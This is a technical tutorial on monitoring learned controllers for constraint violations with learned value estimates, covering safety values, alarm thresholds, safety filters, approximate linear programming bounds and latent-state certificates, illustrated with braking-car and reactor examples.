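# Monitoring learned controllers for constraint violations using learned value estimates

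## What a value estimate is and how it becomes an alarm

A controller is a rule that picks an action from what a system observes. A thermostat, for example, has a rule that fits in one sentence. The neural networks that steer experimental cars and robot arms are also controllers (engineers usually say *policy*), but their rules are learned in training, and nobody can tell just by inspecting a network what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. A constraint is a condition that must hold at every moment, such as a temperature staying below a limit. A learned controller can drift towards breaking a constraint while every instrument still shows a normal reading.

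A value estimate is a learned function that takes a description of the present situation and returns one number, a prediction of future cost or future safety margin. A monitor raises an alarm when this number crosses a threshold, which is meant to give earlier notice of constraint violations. A safety filter is a monitor that also replaces or corrects the controller's action.

A value estimate depends heavily on which variables describe the system. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines the state as the variables that suffice to characterize a system and its environment and to predict their behaviour. For a car approaching a wall, these are its position and speed, the grip of the road and the condition of the brakes. A value estimate is rarely computed from the whole state. Its inputs are features, which are quantities that a designer chose or that another network learned to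 extract from sensor data.

Checking whether a system violates a constraint gives a warning too late, because the system can satisfy the constraint now and have no way of satisfying it a moment later. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid doing so. The paper calls such states irrecoverable, and the main purpose of a value estimate is to distinguish them from safe states.

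### Two numbers for the future

One of the two common signals comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. Give every state a cost c. The cost-to-go of a state x is the expected discounted total of all the costs that follow:

J(x) = E[ c(x₀) + γ·c(x₁) + γ²·c(x₂) + … ], starting from x₀ = x

E is the average over any randomness, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. At γ = 0.99, a cost 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. A higher value is worse because it means more expected discounted cost.

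J is the probability that a violation ever happens if the cost is 1 at the first violation and 0 everywhere else, the run ends at that violation, and γ is 1. Sue and colleagues describe an earlier method, SQRL, whose safety critic (a value estimate for a state together with a proposed action) predicts this kind of failure probability. When γ is below 1, J is no longer a probability. With γ at 0.99, for example, J is about 0.5 both for a certain violation 69 steps away and for a 50% chance of an immediate one.

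Control theory supplies the other signal, through a body of work called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts from a margin l(x), which is positive while the constraint holds and negative once the system has broken it. Often the margin is just the distance to the nearest forbidden state. The safety value is the smallest margin that will occur from now on:

V(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of l(xₜ)

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, use this definition for a fixed controller over a finite run. A negative value means that a violation follows. The two signals therefore have opposite signs, and an alarm goes off when J rises above its threshold or V falls below its own. Sign conventions differ between papers. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had to flip the sign of one method to fit it into their tutorial, *Unified Overview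 of Safety Certificate Functions*. Comparing any two results therefore requires checking the sign convention behind each.

Summing a cost over time can rank two futures differently from taking the minimum safety margin. Suppose a reactor has a limit of 100 °C. In one hour-long run it stays at 95 °C throughout. In another it stays at 90 °C for 59 minutes and spends one minute at 101 °C. If the cost is temperature, the second run looks better, with an average margin of 9.8 degrees against 5. But its safety value, the minimum margin, is −1, while the steady run's is +5. A cost that counts only violations would also rank the second run as worse, but it gives a learning algorithm no information until something has failed. Hsu and colleagues give this as the reason critics with a yes-or-no failure cost tend to learn slowly, whereas a continuous margin also carries information about near misses.

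### A car and a wall

A car is 10 m from a wall and can brake at 2 m/s². Stopping from speed v at braking rate a takes v²/2a of road, so under full braking the smallest distance that will remain is

V = d − v²/(2a)

At 6 m/s the car needs 9 m to stop, so V is +1 m and it stops a metre short of the wall. At 7 m/s it needs 12.25 m, so V is −2.25 m and it will hit the wall at 3 m/s even with the brakes fully on. A distance sensor reads 10 m in both cases. At this distance V changes sign at about 6.3 m/s, and nothing visible happens when the car passes that speed.

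*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule with a braking rate of 1 and writes it as −2x₁ − x₂², where x₁ is the position (negative in front of the wall) and x₂ is the speed. This is twice the expression above, so the scale differs but the sign is the same. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a more complex system when they computed the safe region for a simulated vehicle on a race track. The region contracts inward from the track's edges as speed increases.

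Few systems are this simple. Hsu and colleagues put the practical ceiling for exact numerical solution at about six continuous state variables, since the work grows exponentially with their number. Beyond that, engineers fall back on learned approximations, and those usually change the definition a little. A learning algorithm updates the value of each state from the value of the next one, many times over. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the exact safety update is not a contraction, which means that repeating it need not shrink the errors. A discount factor repairs this. For a fixed controller, Wang and colleagues write

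V(x) = min{ l(x), (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·V(next state) }

This is the exact safety value when γ = 1 and the present margin when γ = 0. Between those values, γ determines how far in advance the warning comes.

The 7 m/s car shows how much the choice of γ can matter. If we treat the wall as a line that the car can cross, the car's distance from it under full braking, in one-second steps, is 10, 4, 0, −2 and finally −2.25 m. The exact value at the start is therefore −2.25. With γ = 0.9 the formula gives about −0.26, which is only just an alarm. With γ = 0.5 it gives about +5.7, which raises no alarm even though the car will hit the wall in two seconds. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states that the discounted equation approaches the exact one as γ approaches 1, and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*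 (2024) calls the discounted solution a good approximation but not an exact reachability value. A positive discounted value is thus weaker evidence of safety than a positive exact one, even without any learning error.

### Which question the value is for

The braking formula assumes that the car brakes, but the controller may not brake. A value estimate is of little use until its designer has decided which behavior its prediction assumes.

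The most direct choice is to ask what happens if the present controller carries on. The safety value above, with the controller held fixed, is the answer, and so is the cost-to-go. Alternatively one can ask what happens if the best possible rescue starts now. Wang and colleagues define that value as the largest minimum margin that any sequence of actions could achieve:

V*(x) = max over all action sequences of [ min over t ≥ 0 of l(xₜ) ]

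For unpredictable surroundings, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* gives a stricter version that takes the worst case over disturbances such as wind or another driver.

The rescue value can never be lower than the present controller's value, because continuing with that controller is one of the options. An alarm can help prevent a violation when the controller's value is negative but the rescue value is still positive. For example, if a controller holds the car at 6 m/s and never brakes, its safety value is already negative because the car will reach the wall, but the rescue value is still +1 m. Someone who gets the alarm at this point can prevent the crash. Once the rescue value is also negative, the alarm is still correct but too late for prevention.

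A monitor built on the rescue value raises no alarm until the last moment at which rescue is possible, however badly the controller behaves before then. Using the present controller's value instead gives earlier warnings, but the monitor goes out of date whenever the controller changes. Boetius and Leue encountered this problem when designing a method to repair unsafe controllers. After each repair, the safety critic may no longer detect known failures, so they retrain it together with the controller.

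A controller trained by reinforcement learning often comes with a third value, a prediction of how well its own task will go. Boetius and Leue compare the ordinary critic, which learns the expected discounted sum of task rewards, with the safety critic, which learns the minimum margin. The ordinary critic is already available, but it makes an unreliable alarm because a low task value only sometimes accompanies danger. A delivery car parked 10 m from a wall behind a closed road has a very low task value and a safety value of +10 m. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids every collision by never moving, which may leave its customers dissatisfied. The opposite error is worse. The car doing 7 m/s has a high task value because it is ahead of schedule, even though it is in danger. Designers can add a crash penalty to the task reward, but a low value could then reflect either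 lateness or danger, and an operator couldn't tell which from the number alone.

### From value to alarm

The natural threshold for an exact safety value is zero, but Sue and colleagues point out that with a learned estimate, the boundary between safe and irrecoverable states may lie at some other value. They advise starting from zero and raising the threshold until the system is cautious enough. With a threshold of +1.5 m, the car at 6 m/s sets off the alarm although it could stop with a metre to spare.

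An alarm threshold deserves some suspicion because it may have been calibrated for a quantity other than the value function. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a filter for a robot arm whose user supplies a picture of the situation to avoid. They statistically calibrated a threshold for the similarity between the present scene and the picture, then applied that threshold to the value function, which they had not calibrated. They acknowledge this and assume that the value function's errors are marginal. Calibrating it directly would have required stronger assumptions about access to labels of the truly unsafe states, and such labels are usually unavailable.

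A monitor can miss a failure, so that a violation occurs with no alarm before it, or raise a false alarm, when no violation would have followed. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Percentages can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs end in a violation, and a monitor catches 18 of the 20 and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 980. It misses 10% of failures, which may be tolerable, but 49 of its 67 alarms are false, and an operator who has noticed this will soon stop reacting to them.

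A correct alarm is useful only if its lead time, the interval between alarm and violation, is long enough to act in. The car that holds 6 m/s from 10 m reaches the wall after 1.67 seconds, which is the lead time of an alarm raised at the start. But full braking must begin before the car has covered one metre, which leaves only 0.17 seconds to react. The lead time therefore overstates the time available to act by a factor of ten. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says that a system which hands control to a backup should leave enough lead time for sensing and switching delays.

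Some value functions can be converted directly into a time to failure. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each step inside the safe set earns a reward of 1, and the step that leaves it earns −1/(1 − γ). A run that leaves after k steps has a value of (1 − 2γᵏ)/(1 − γ). When the outcome is uncertain, the value gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. At γ = 0.99, a value of 0 means the expected time to failure is at least 69 steps, if the estimate is accurate.

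Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the unsafe case ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to how any of them will behave in service. An estimate that always reads 5 m too high would rank every approach to the wall correctly and have an AUROC of 1, but with its threshold at zero it would raise no alarm for the car at 7 m/s. AUROC also doesn't measure lead time.

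### Monitors and filters

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A monitor issued a spoken altitude warning in the cockpit and then a command to pull up, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times with rising urgency. The monitor could only warn, and the unconscious pilot could not respond. The aircraft was also fitted with a filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had introduced less than two years earlier. It detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

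Accounts of safety filters largely agree on the parts. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) and Wang and colleagues both list a monitor that returns a margin, a fallback controller, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over. *Physical AI* adds that a filter checks every command and can alter it without triggering an alarm. The simplest rule switches to the fallback at the edge of the safe set. This leaves the controller the most freedom, but Wang and colleagues warn that control can chatter between the two when the controller keeps pushing towards that edge. Other filters intervene more smoothly by choosing, at each step, the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed.

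An alarm prevents a violation only if the system acts on it, and acting on it can reduce task completion. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) compares raising an alarm alone with stopping at the alarm, using a robot-arm controller that works from camera images and verbal instructions. When nothing stopped the arm, 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe set. No fault-free run raised an alarm. Stopping the arm at the alarm cut task completion from 6.67% to 5.56%, but the controller rarely completed the task even without stopping, so completion had little room to fall. Completion rose to 56.11% only after the researchers updated the controller with the data they had collected.

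Runs without intervention also make it possible to count false alarms, because once a filter intervenes, nobody can observe whether a violation would have followed.

### A wrong estimate and missing information

A monitor that stays silent before a crash may suffer from either of two faults, and they call for different repairs.

Suppose the features are distance and speed, and the estimate for the car at 7 m/s is +0.5 m when the correct value is −2.25 m, perhaps because the training data held few fast approaches. This is estimation error, because the two features determine the correct value and more data or a better fit can bring the estimate closer to it.

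Without speed as an input, a value estimate based on distance alone must be the same for both cars, because both are at 10 m. A monitor using that estimate will either raise an alarm for both, one of them false, or for neither, and miss a crash. No training method can fix this, and extra data may make the monitor look better than it is. If 99 of every 100 cars at that distance drive at 6 m/s and one at 7 m/s, the estimate with the smallest squared error is +0.97 m, which is almost exactly right for the 99 slower cars, but a monitor using it misses every crash.

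Past observations can sometimes recover the lost information. Two distance readings a tenth of a second apart, 10.6 m and then 10.0 m, show a speed of 6 m/s, and a first reading of 10.7 m would have shown 7 m/s. Hsu and colleagues use the term information state for everything relevant that a system knows from the start or has observed since, and a value estimate that uses recent history can draw on more of it. But as long as the car holds its speed, past distance readings can't distinguish a wet road from a dry one. If the car can brake at only 1.5 m/s² on the wet road, stopping from 6 m/s takes 12 m, and the safety value at 10 m drops from +1 to −2.

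## Mathematical results on estimating cost from chosen features

The simplest learned value estimate is a weighted sum. A designer chooses K features, written φ₁ to φ_K, each of which turns the state x into a number, and a fitting procedure finds a weight r for each one:

Ĵ(x) = r₁·φ₁(x) + r₂·φ₂(x) + … + r_K·φ_K(x)

Here Ĵ is the estimate and J is the true cost-to-go of the current controller. A feature may be a raw sensor reading or something computed from readings, such as the square of a speed, so the estimate can be nonlinear in the readings even though it is linear in the weights. In *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, de Farias and Van Roy used 35 features for a network of four job queues, one for every product of the queue lengths up to the third degree. They call such features basis functions. Much of the theory concerns weighted sums because the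 best weights can be found by ordinary least squares or linear programming.

### Which feature raised the alarm

It is easy to see how much each term contributes to a weighted sum. Suppose a reactor's estimate is 0.02 for every degree above normal temperature plus 0.01 for every percentage point of missing coolant flow, with an alarm at 0.5. If the reactor is 5 degrees too hot and the flow is 45% short, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.45. The estimate is therefore 0.55, which sets off the alarm, and the operator can see that most of it comes from the low coolant flow.

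Correlated features make this reading unreliable. Suppose the reactor has two thermometers that agreed throughout the training data. Weights of 0.02 and 0 fit those data as well as 0.01 and 0.01, or 0.05 and −0.03, because each pair adds up to 0.02. When both thermometers read 10 degrees above normal, each pair gives a total of 0.2, but with the last pair the display attributes 0.5 to the first thermometer and shows the second lowering the risk by 0.3. Real sensors differ slightly, and the noise in those differences determines the weights, so refitting on another week's data can change the breakdown completely while hardly changing the estimate.

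While the two thermometers' readings stay correlated, their terms add up to 0.2 for all three pairs of weights. If the second thermometer fails and shows a normal temperature while the first still shows 10 degrees above normal, the three pairs give 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, so the choice of weights affects the alarm. Powers of a single quantity cause the same problem, since a queue length, its square and its cube all rise together.

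### What an average fit does to a rare failure

Take cars that are 10 m from a wall and start braking fully at that point. Those doing 6 m/s stop in time, at a cost of 0, and those doing 7 m/s hit the wall, at a cost of 1. Suppose 95% of the data are slow cars and 5% are fast ones. If distance is the only feature, the estimate at 10 m is a single number θ, and least squares chooses the θ that minimises

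0.95·θ² + 0.05·(1 − θ)²

The mean squared error is lowest at θ = 0.05, where it is only 0.0475, and 0.05 is the correct average cost of a car at 10 m. Yet at that distance a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 never raises an alarm, and one with a threshold below 0.05 always does, with 19 of every 20 alarms false. Giving the two groups equal weight in the fit would raise θ to 0.5, but cars in both groups would still get the same estimate.

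Adding speed v as a feature separates the slow cars from the fast ones. The estimate v − 6 is 0 for the slow cars and 1 for the fast ones, so a threshold of 0.5 now works for both, but it still fails at some speeds in between. A car at 6.4 m/s needs 10.24 m to stop, so it hits the wall, but its estimate is only 0.4. This is estimation error, since a straight line can't match a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at about 6.3 m/s. A designer can avoid the problem by predicting the safety margin instead, because the margin, d − 0.25·v², is exactly a weighted sum of distance and squared speed.

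Some methods deliberately merge states to make a problem small enough to solve. *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Li, Hammar and Bertsekas, 2025) uses the example of a search for treasure at N sites, any of which may hold one. It groups states by the most valuable site that still has a treasure, which reduces 2ᴺ + 1 states to N + 1 groups. For 20 sites, that is 21 groups instead of more than a million states. With two sites, however, "treasure at site 1 only" and "treasure at both" fall into the same group if site 1 is the more valuable, so averaging within the group would hide any difference in cost that depended on the second treasure.

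### The projection bound

Temporal-difference learning fits the weights while the system runs. After each step, it moves the estimate for the previous state towards the cost just incurred plus γ times the estimate for the new state. De Farias and Van Roy remarked that the method had no convergence proofs or effective error bounds for general control problems, in which the controller also changes. When the controller is fixed and the estimate is a weighted sum of features, proving an error bound takes only a few lines.

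Let d(x) be the share of time that the controller spends in state x in the long run, and measure the size of an error f by

‖f‖ = √( Σₓ d(x)·f(x)² )

For any function J of the state, TJ is the function that gives, at each state, the immediate cost plus γ times the expected value of J at the next state. The true cost-to-go satisfies J = TJ. When d describes how often the controller visits each state, averaging over next states cannot increase the size of an error, so applying T to two functions multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. ΠJ is the weighted sum of features closest to J under the same distance. Temporal-difference learning converges to the estimate Ĵ that satisfies Ĵ = Π(TĴ).

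The error J − Ĵ has two parts. One is J − ΠJ, which no choice of weights can remove. The other is ΠJ − Ĵ, which equals Π(TJ − TĴ) and so has a size of at most γ·‖J − Ĵ‖. These parts are at right angles to each other, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖J − Ĵ‖² ≤ ‖J − ΠJ‖² + γ²·‖J − Ĵ‖², and therefore

‖J − Ĵ‖ ≤ ‖J − ΠJ‖ / √(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99, the error is at most 7.1 times the smallest error that the features allow.

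Weighting errors by d(x) is a problem for a monitor because large errors in rarely visited states barely affect the total. Suppose the controller spends one step in 10,000 in states that lead to a violation, and the estimate there is 0 when it should be 1. If the estimate is perfect everywhere else, the total error is only √0.0001, or 0.01, even though the estimate misses every failure. Oversampling the dangerous states can address this, and a least-squares fit to completed runs allows it. Temporal-difference learning loses its guarantee under oversampling, since the shrinking step in the proof requires d to be the controller's own visiting frequencies. The guarantee is also lost when the training data are logs from a different controller.

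### Approximate linear programming

Approximate linear programming, which Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed in 1985, fits the weights using a list of inequalities instead of the average. De Farias and Van Roy later worked out how large its errors can be.

It starts from J*(x), the lowest cost-to-go that any controller could achieve from state x. Let c(x,a) be the cost of taking action a in state x, and p(y|x,a) the probability that the next state is y. J* solves Bellman's equation:

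J*(x) = min over a of [ c(x,a) + γ·Σ_y p(y|x,a)·J*(y) ]

Linear programming relaxes this equation to one inequality for each state and action:

J(x) ≤ c(x,a) + γ·Σ_y p(y|x,a)·J(y)

J can be any candidate function in this inequality. Suppose the best action in some state has a 10% chance of causing an immediate violation, which has a cost of 1, and otherwise leads to a permanently safe state. The inequalities then require J to be at most 0.1 in the original state.

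Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2009), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program*, give a short proof that any function satisfying all the inequalities lies at or below J*. Write BJ for the minimum of the right-hand side over actions. The inequalities then amount to J ≤ BJ. Applying B to both sides preserves the order, so BJ ≤ B(BJ), and so on up a chain that converges to J*. Since J* satisfies the inequalities too, it is the largest function that does. The linear program therefore maximises

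Σₓ ν(x)·J(x)

where the ν(x) are positive numbers called state-relevance weights. In this exact version the answer is J* whatever the weights are.

The approximate version replaces J with the weighted sum Ĵ. This reduces the number of unknowns from one per state to K but leaves the number of inequalities unchanged. The state-relevance weights ν now affect the solution. Every candidate lies below J*, so maximising the ν-weighted total is the same as minimising the ν-weighted distance to J*, and the estimate will be closest where ν is large.

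De Farias and Van Roy tested this on a single queue with an adjustable service rate. The features were a constant, x, x² and x³, where x is the queue length. With ν(x) proportional to 0.9ˣ, a queue of 50 jobs gets about 0.5% of the weight of an empty one, and the estimate was good for short queues and poor for long ones. With 0.999ˣ it gets 95%, and the estimate was almost exact for long queues. The first choice produced the better controller, with an average cost of 2.92 against 4.82 (the optimum was 2.72), because a well-run queue is seldom long. The second choice would be better for warning of an overflowing queue.

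### How far the estimate can be from the optimum

Suppose the weights ν add up to 1 and one of the features is a constant. Let ε be the smallest worst-case error that any choice of feature weights can achieve:

ε = min over r of [ max over x of |J*(x) − Σₖ rₖ·φₖ(x)| ]

De Farias and Van Roy prove that the solution Ĵ of the approximate linear program satisfies

Σₓ ν(x)·|J*(x) − Ĵ(x)| ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

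The best-fitting weighted sum may violate some of the inequalities. Subtracting a constant k from it lowers the left side of each inequality by k but the right side by only γk, so k = ε(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) is large enough to satisfy them all. The lowered function is within 2ε/(1 − γ) of J* everywhere, and the program's solution is at least as close to J* in ν-weighted average distance.

At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 200. If the cost-to-go lies between 0 and 1, as it does when the only cost is 1 at the first violation, features that can match J* to within 0.005 still give an error bound of 1, which is uninformative. De Farias and Van Roy suspect that the bound is too loose for practical use.

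Their improved version measures errors relative to a function V, which must be positive in every state and must itself be a weighted sum of the features. Its discounted expected value has to fall at every step, whatever the action:

β = max over x and a of [ γ·Σ_y p(y|x,a)·V(y) / V(x) ] < 1

They call V a Lyapunov function, after a similar device in the theory of stability. The bound becomes

Σₓ ν(x)·|J*(x) − Ĵ(x)| ≤ [ 2·Σₓ ν(x)·V(x) / (1 − β) ] · ε_V

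where ε_V is defined like ε, except that the error at each state x is first divided by V(x). Setting V = 1 everywhere gives β = γ and recovers the simple bound.

Suppose that, for a queue of length x, J* has the form ρ₂x² + ρ₁x + ρ₀, and the only features are x² and a constant. The missing term ρ₁x produces an error that grows with the queue, so the simple bound gets worse as the queue's capacity increases. De Farias and Van Roy divide the error by V(x) = x² + 2/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.98, V(x) is x² + 100, and x/(x² + 100) never exceeds 0.05, however long the queue. *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*, their shorter account of the work, reaches a similar result for a chain of queues, where the bound does not grow with the number of queues.

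They recommend a V that is large in undesirable regions, where J* is large, so that errors there count for less. This suits controller design, since a good controller rarely visits those regions. A monitor needs the opposite weighting, because this choice makes the guarantee weakest in the states that should trigger an alarm.

### What a high or low reading proves

The inequalities do give a monitor something that an average fit cannot. The estimate lies below the optimal cost-to-go, which in turn lies below the cost-to-go of the controller now running:

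Ĵ(x) ≤ J*(x) ≤ J(x)

If Ĵ(x) is above the alarm threshold, J(x) must be too. If the first violation has a cost of 1, an estimate of 0.6 means that the probability of a violation is at least 0.6, since discounting can only lower the expected cost. This bound holds in every state, including those the controller almost never visits, provided the transition probabilities in the inequalities are right. Because the bound is on expected cost, up to 40% of alarms at an estimate of 0.6 could still be false.

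A low Ĵ does not show that the monitored controller is safe. Ĵ may be far below J* because the features are poor, or J* itself may be low because a better controller would avoid the danger. An alarm on Ĵ also comes late, as does one on the rescue value, because a reading of 0.6 means that even under the best controller, the probability of a violation is at least 0.6.

The braking cars show that a missing feature can make the estimate uninformative. If we treat each run as a single step, the inequalities at 10 m are θ ≤ 0 for the slow car and θ ≤ 1 for the fast one, so the largest θ that satisfies both is 0, whatever the share of fast cars. In general, when several states have the same feature values, the estimate can be no higher than the lowest optimal cost among them.

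A designer monitoring one particular controller can keep only the inequalities for the actions that controller takes. The estimate then lies below J but no longer has to lie below J*, so a monitor using it can warn earlier. Reversing the inequalities produces an estimate that lies above J, which de Farias and Van Roy use to bound the cost of a simple queueing rule from above. A monitor could compute both estimates, raise an alarm when the lower one is above the threshold, and clear the state only when the upper one is below it. For the cars at 10 m, with distance as the only feature, the two estimates are 0 and 1, so the monitor correctly neither raises an alarm nor clears the state.

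### Sampled and relaxed inequalities

Few real systems are small enough for anyone to impose an inequality for every state and action. The usual answer is to sample them. Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, quote a rule for how many are enough. If the program has K features and a unique solution, then with

M ≥ (2/ξ)·ln(1/δ) + 2K + (2K/ξ)·ln(2/ξ)

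independent samples, the solution breaks at most a fraction ξ of all the inequalities, with probability at least 1 − δ. For five features and ξ = δ = 0.01, about 6,230 samples suffice, whether the system has a thousand states or a billion.

But the fraction ξ is measured under the distribution that the samples came from. If that distribution seldom produces states close to failure, the violated 1% can include the inequalities at all of those states. The system can also move far outside the sampled states, as it did in De Farias and Van Roy's eight-queue experiment. They imposed the inequalities at 5,000 sampled states, in which the network held at most 235 jobs, and then simulated the resulting controller for 50 million steps. It beat the best rule of thumb, with an average of 136.67 jobs in the system against 153.82. But at one point the network held 649 jobs, and no sampled inequality constrained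 the estimate in a state like that.

Broken inequalities also damage readings elsewhere, because each state's limit depends on the estimates for the states that follow. Desai and colleagues work out by how much. Let s(x) ≥ 0 be the amount by which the estimate breaks its inequality at x. Then

Ĵ(x) ≤ J*(x) + E[ s(x₀) + γ·s(x₁) + γ²·s(x₂) + … ]

where the expectation follows the optimal controller from x₀ = x. A violation of 0.005 in every state looks harmless, but at γ = 0.99 it can add up to 0.5, and a reading of 0.5 then proves nothing. A high reading keeps its full force only if the optimal controller, starting from that state, never reaches a broken inequality.

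Desai and colleagues nevertheless deliberately break the inequalities. They point out that a few rarely visited or pathological states can keep the whole estimate low, so their smoothed program allows violations up to a fixed average budget. On the game Tetris, its controllers outperformed those from the ordinary program by an order of magnitude. For the cars at 10 m, an average budget of 0.19 would raise the estimate from 0 to 0.2. The slow car, whose true cost is 0, would also get an estimate of 0.2. A better average approximation may be well worth having in a controller, but an alarm based on it no longer proves that the true cost is at least as high as the estimate.

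### Adding features automatically

All these bounds compare the estimate with the best estimate the given features allow. Desai and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect more. Choosing better features is therefore the main way to improve an estimate, and several methods now choose features without an expert.

Pakiman, Nadarajah and colleagues (2019), in *Self-guided Approximate Linear Programs*, draw features at random, for example cosines of random combinations of the state variables. Their worst-case error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of features, so halving the error takes four times as many features. They also require each new estimate to be at least as high as the previous one in every state. For a monitor with a fixed threshold, this would mean that adding features can trigger new alarms but never remove existing ones. Their analysis assumes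 that the optimal cost-to-go is continuous, so the guarantee does not cover the yes-or-no costs that many safety critics predict. For example, a braking car's safety margin varies continuously with its speed, but a cost of 1 for hitting the wall jumps from 0 to 1 at 6.3 m/s.

Fathi and Lee derive new features from the model of the system instead. Their procedure starts with a single constant feature and solves the approximate linear program. It then computes BĴ, the right-hand side of Bellman's equation for the current estimate, adds it to the features and solves the program again. In a crash-avoidance problem, the first new feature would identify states in which a crash on the next step is unavoidable, and later rounds would extend that information to earlier states. The procedure stops when the largest gap between BĴ and Ĵ, divided by 1 − γ, falls below a chosen tolerance. This quantity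 is an upper limit on the error in every state, including rare ones, so it is a more useful guarantee for a monitor than a weighted average.

Computing BĴ requires known transition probabilities, and the proof that the procedure reaches its tolerance assumes a finite number of states and a positive ν in each. A further result, on how much each new feature improves the estimate, also assumes that the best action is unique wherever an inequality holds with equality. On inventory problems small enough to check in full, the bound on the relative error averaged 2.45 × 10⁻⁷ with the procedure's features, compared with 3.57 for features recommended by experts and at least 6.44 for random ones.

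For larger problems, Fathi and Lee sample the inequalities and compute the new feature only on a set of states selected in advance. Outside that set, the new feature repeats the current estimate. The reported errors are very small, averaging 2.56 × 10⁻⁵ on large inventory problems, but they cover only the selected states. Fathi and Lee state that the algorithm can stop without being accurate elsewhere, and the largest term in their bound on the remaining error generally comes from outside the selected set. A monitor built this way depends on someone identifying the dangerous states beforehand.

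Learned features also make an alarm harder to explain. An operator understands "coolant flow" but not the fourth function in a series of Bellman updates. Successive updates are also so similar that their weights are ambiguous, as they were for the two thermometers.

Such a procedure also cannot add a variable that its model lacks. If the model describes the braking cars only by distance, every feature the procedure generates is a function of distance, no matter how many rounds it runs.

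## Mathematical results on failures the features cannot show

Leaving out speed made the estimates for the braking cars wrong, but the error was limited because the cars' speed is limited. Other missing variables can keep growing while the features stay the same, and then the error has no limit. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) work out when this happens and what a signal computed from incomplete features can still guarantee.

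These results concern controllers that act on a latent state, a short list of numbers z that an encoder computes from what the system observes. A world model predicts how z will change under each action. The encoder and the world model are usually learned, so nobody chooses the numbers in z by hand. The alarm signal h(z), for example a value estimate, is a function of the latent state, but the margin l(x) depends on the true state x.

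### Fibers and certificates

The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all states that the encoder maps to z. If an encoder keeps a car's distance from the wall but drops its speed, all states with the car 10 m from the wall belong to one fiber. Similarly, a hot pan and a cold one can look the same in a cooking robot's camera images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examines this kind of missing information. Any signal computed from z has the same value for every state in the fiber.

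A signal is a certificate if it never overstates the margin:

h(z) ≤ l(x) for every reachable state x, where z is the latent state of x

When a certificate is zero or higher, the constraint holds. Since h has the same value at every state in a fiber, it can't exceed the lowest margin on that fiber, just as the linear programming estimates couldn't exceed the lowest cost among states with the same features. A value estimate that never exceeds the safety value is also a certificate, because the smallest future margin can't exceed the present one.

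Two starting states are indistinguishable if, under the controller in use, they produce the same z at every moment. The controller acts on z alone, so its actions are the same too. Two states that start in the same fiber can still be distinguishable. For example, the cars doing 6 and 7 m/s both start at 10 m, but their distances differ a tenth of a second later.

### The earlier bound on model error

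Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already asked what a guarantee proved for the world model is worth on the real system. Their signal is a barrier function, which means that under the world model its rate of change satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

for some positive constant α. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never crosses zero.

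The real latent state moves a little differently from the prediction. Let μ be the largest difference between its true and predicted rates of change, and L the steepest slope of h. On the real system the inequality weakens to

dh/dt ≥ −α·h − L·μ

The right-hand side is zero at h = −L·μ/α, so h may drop below zero but never below that level. A designer can allow for model error by adding a margin of L·μ/α.

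In one of their examples, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder keeps three of the six numbers in the full state, two for the vehicles' relative position and one for the controlled vehicle's heading. A disturbance missing from the model can push the vehicles together at a speed of up to 1. With α = 2 and a slope of 1, the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforces a distance of 5 units. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, the controlled vehicle reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other.

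For larger systems the margin can be too big to be useful. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to a quadrotor carrying a suspended load through a gate, with an encoder that compressed 16 state variables to eight. The largest model error they measured was 2.46. After they allowed for it, the remaining margin was negative for all three safety signals, so they could not certify the real system. To cover sensor error, they also evaluated each signal over a set of states around the estimated one. The quadrotor then passed through the gate without a collision in all five runs, compared with one in five when they evaluated only the estimated state. Better sensors would shrink such a set, but they would not narrow a fiber, because its width depends on the encoder.

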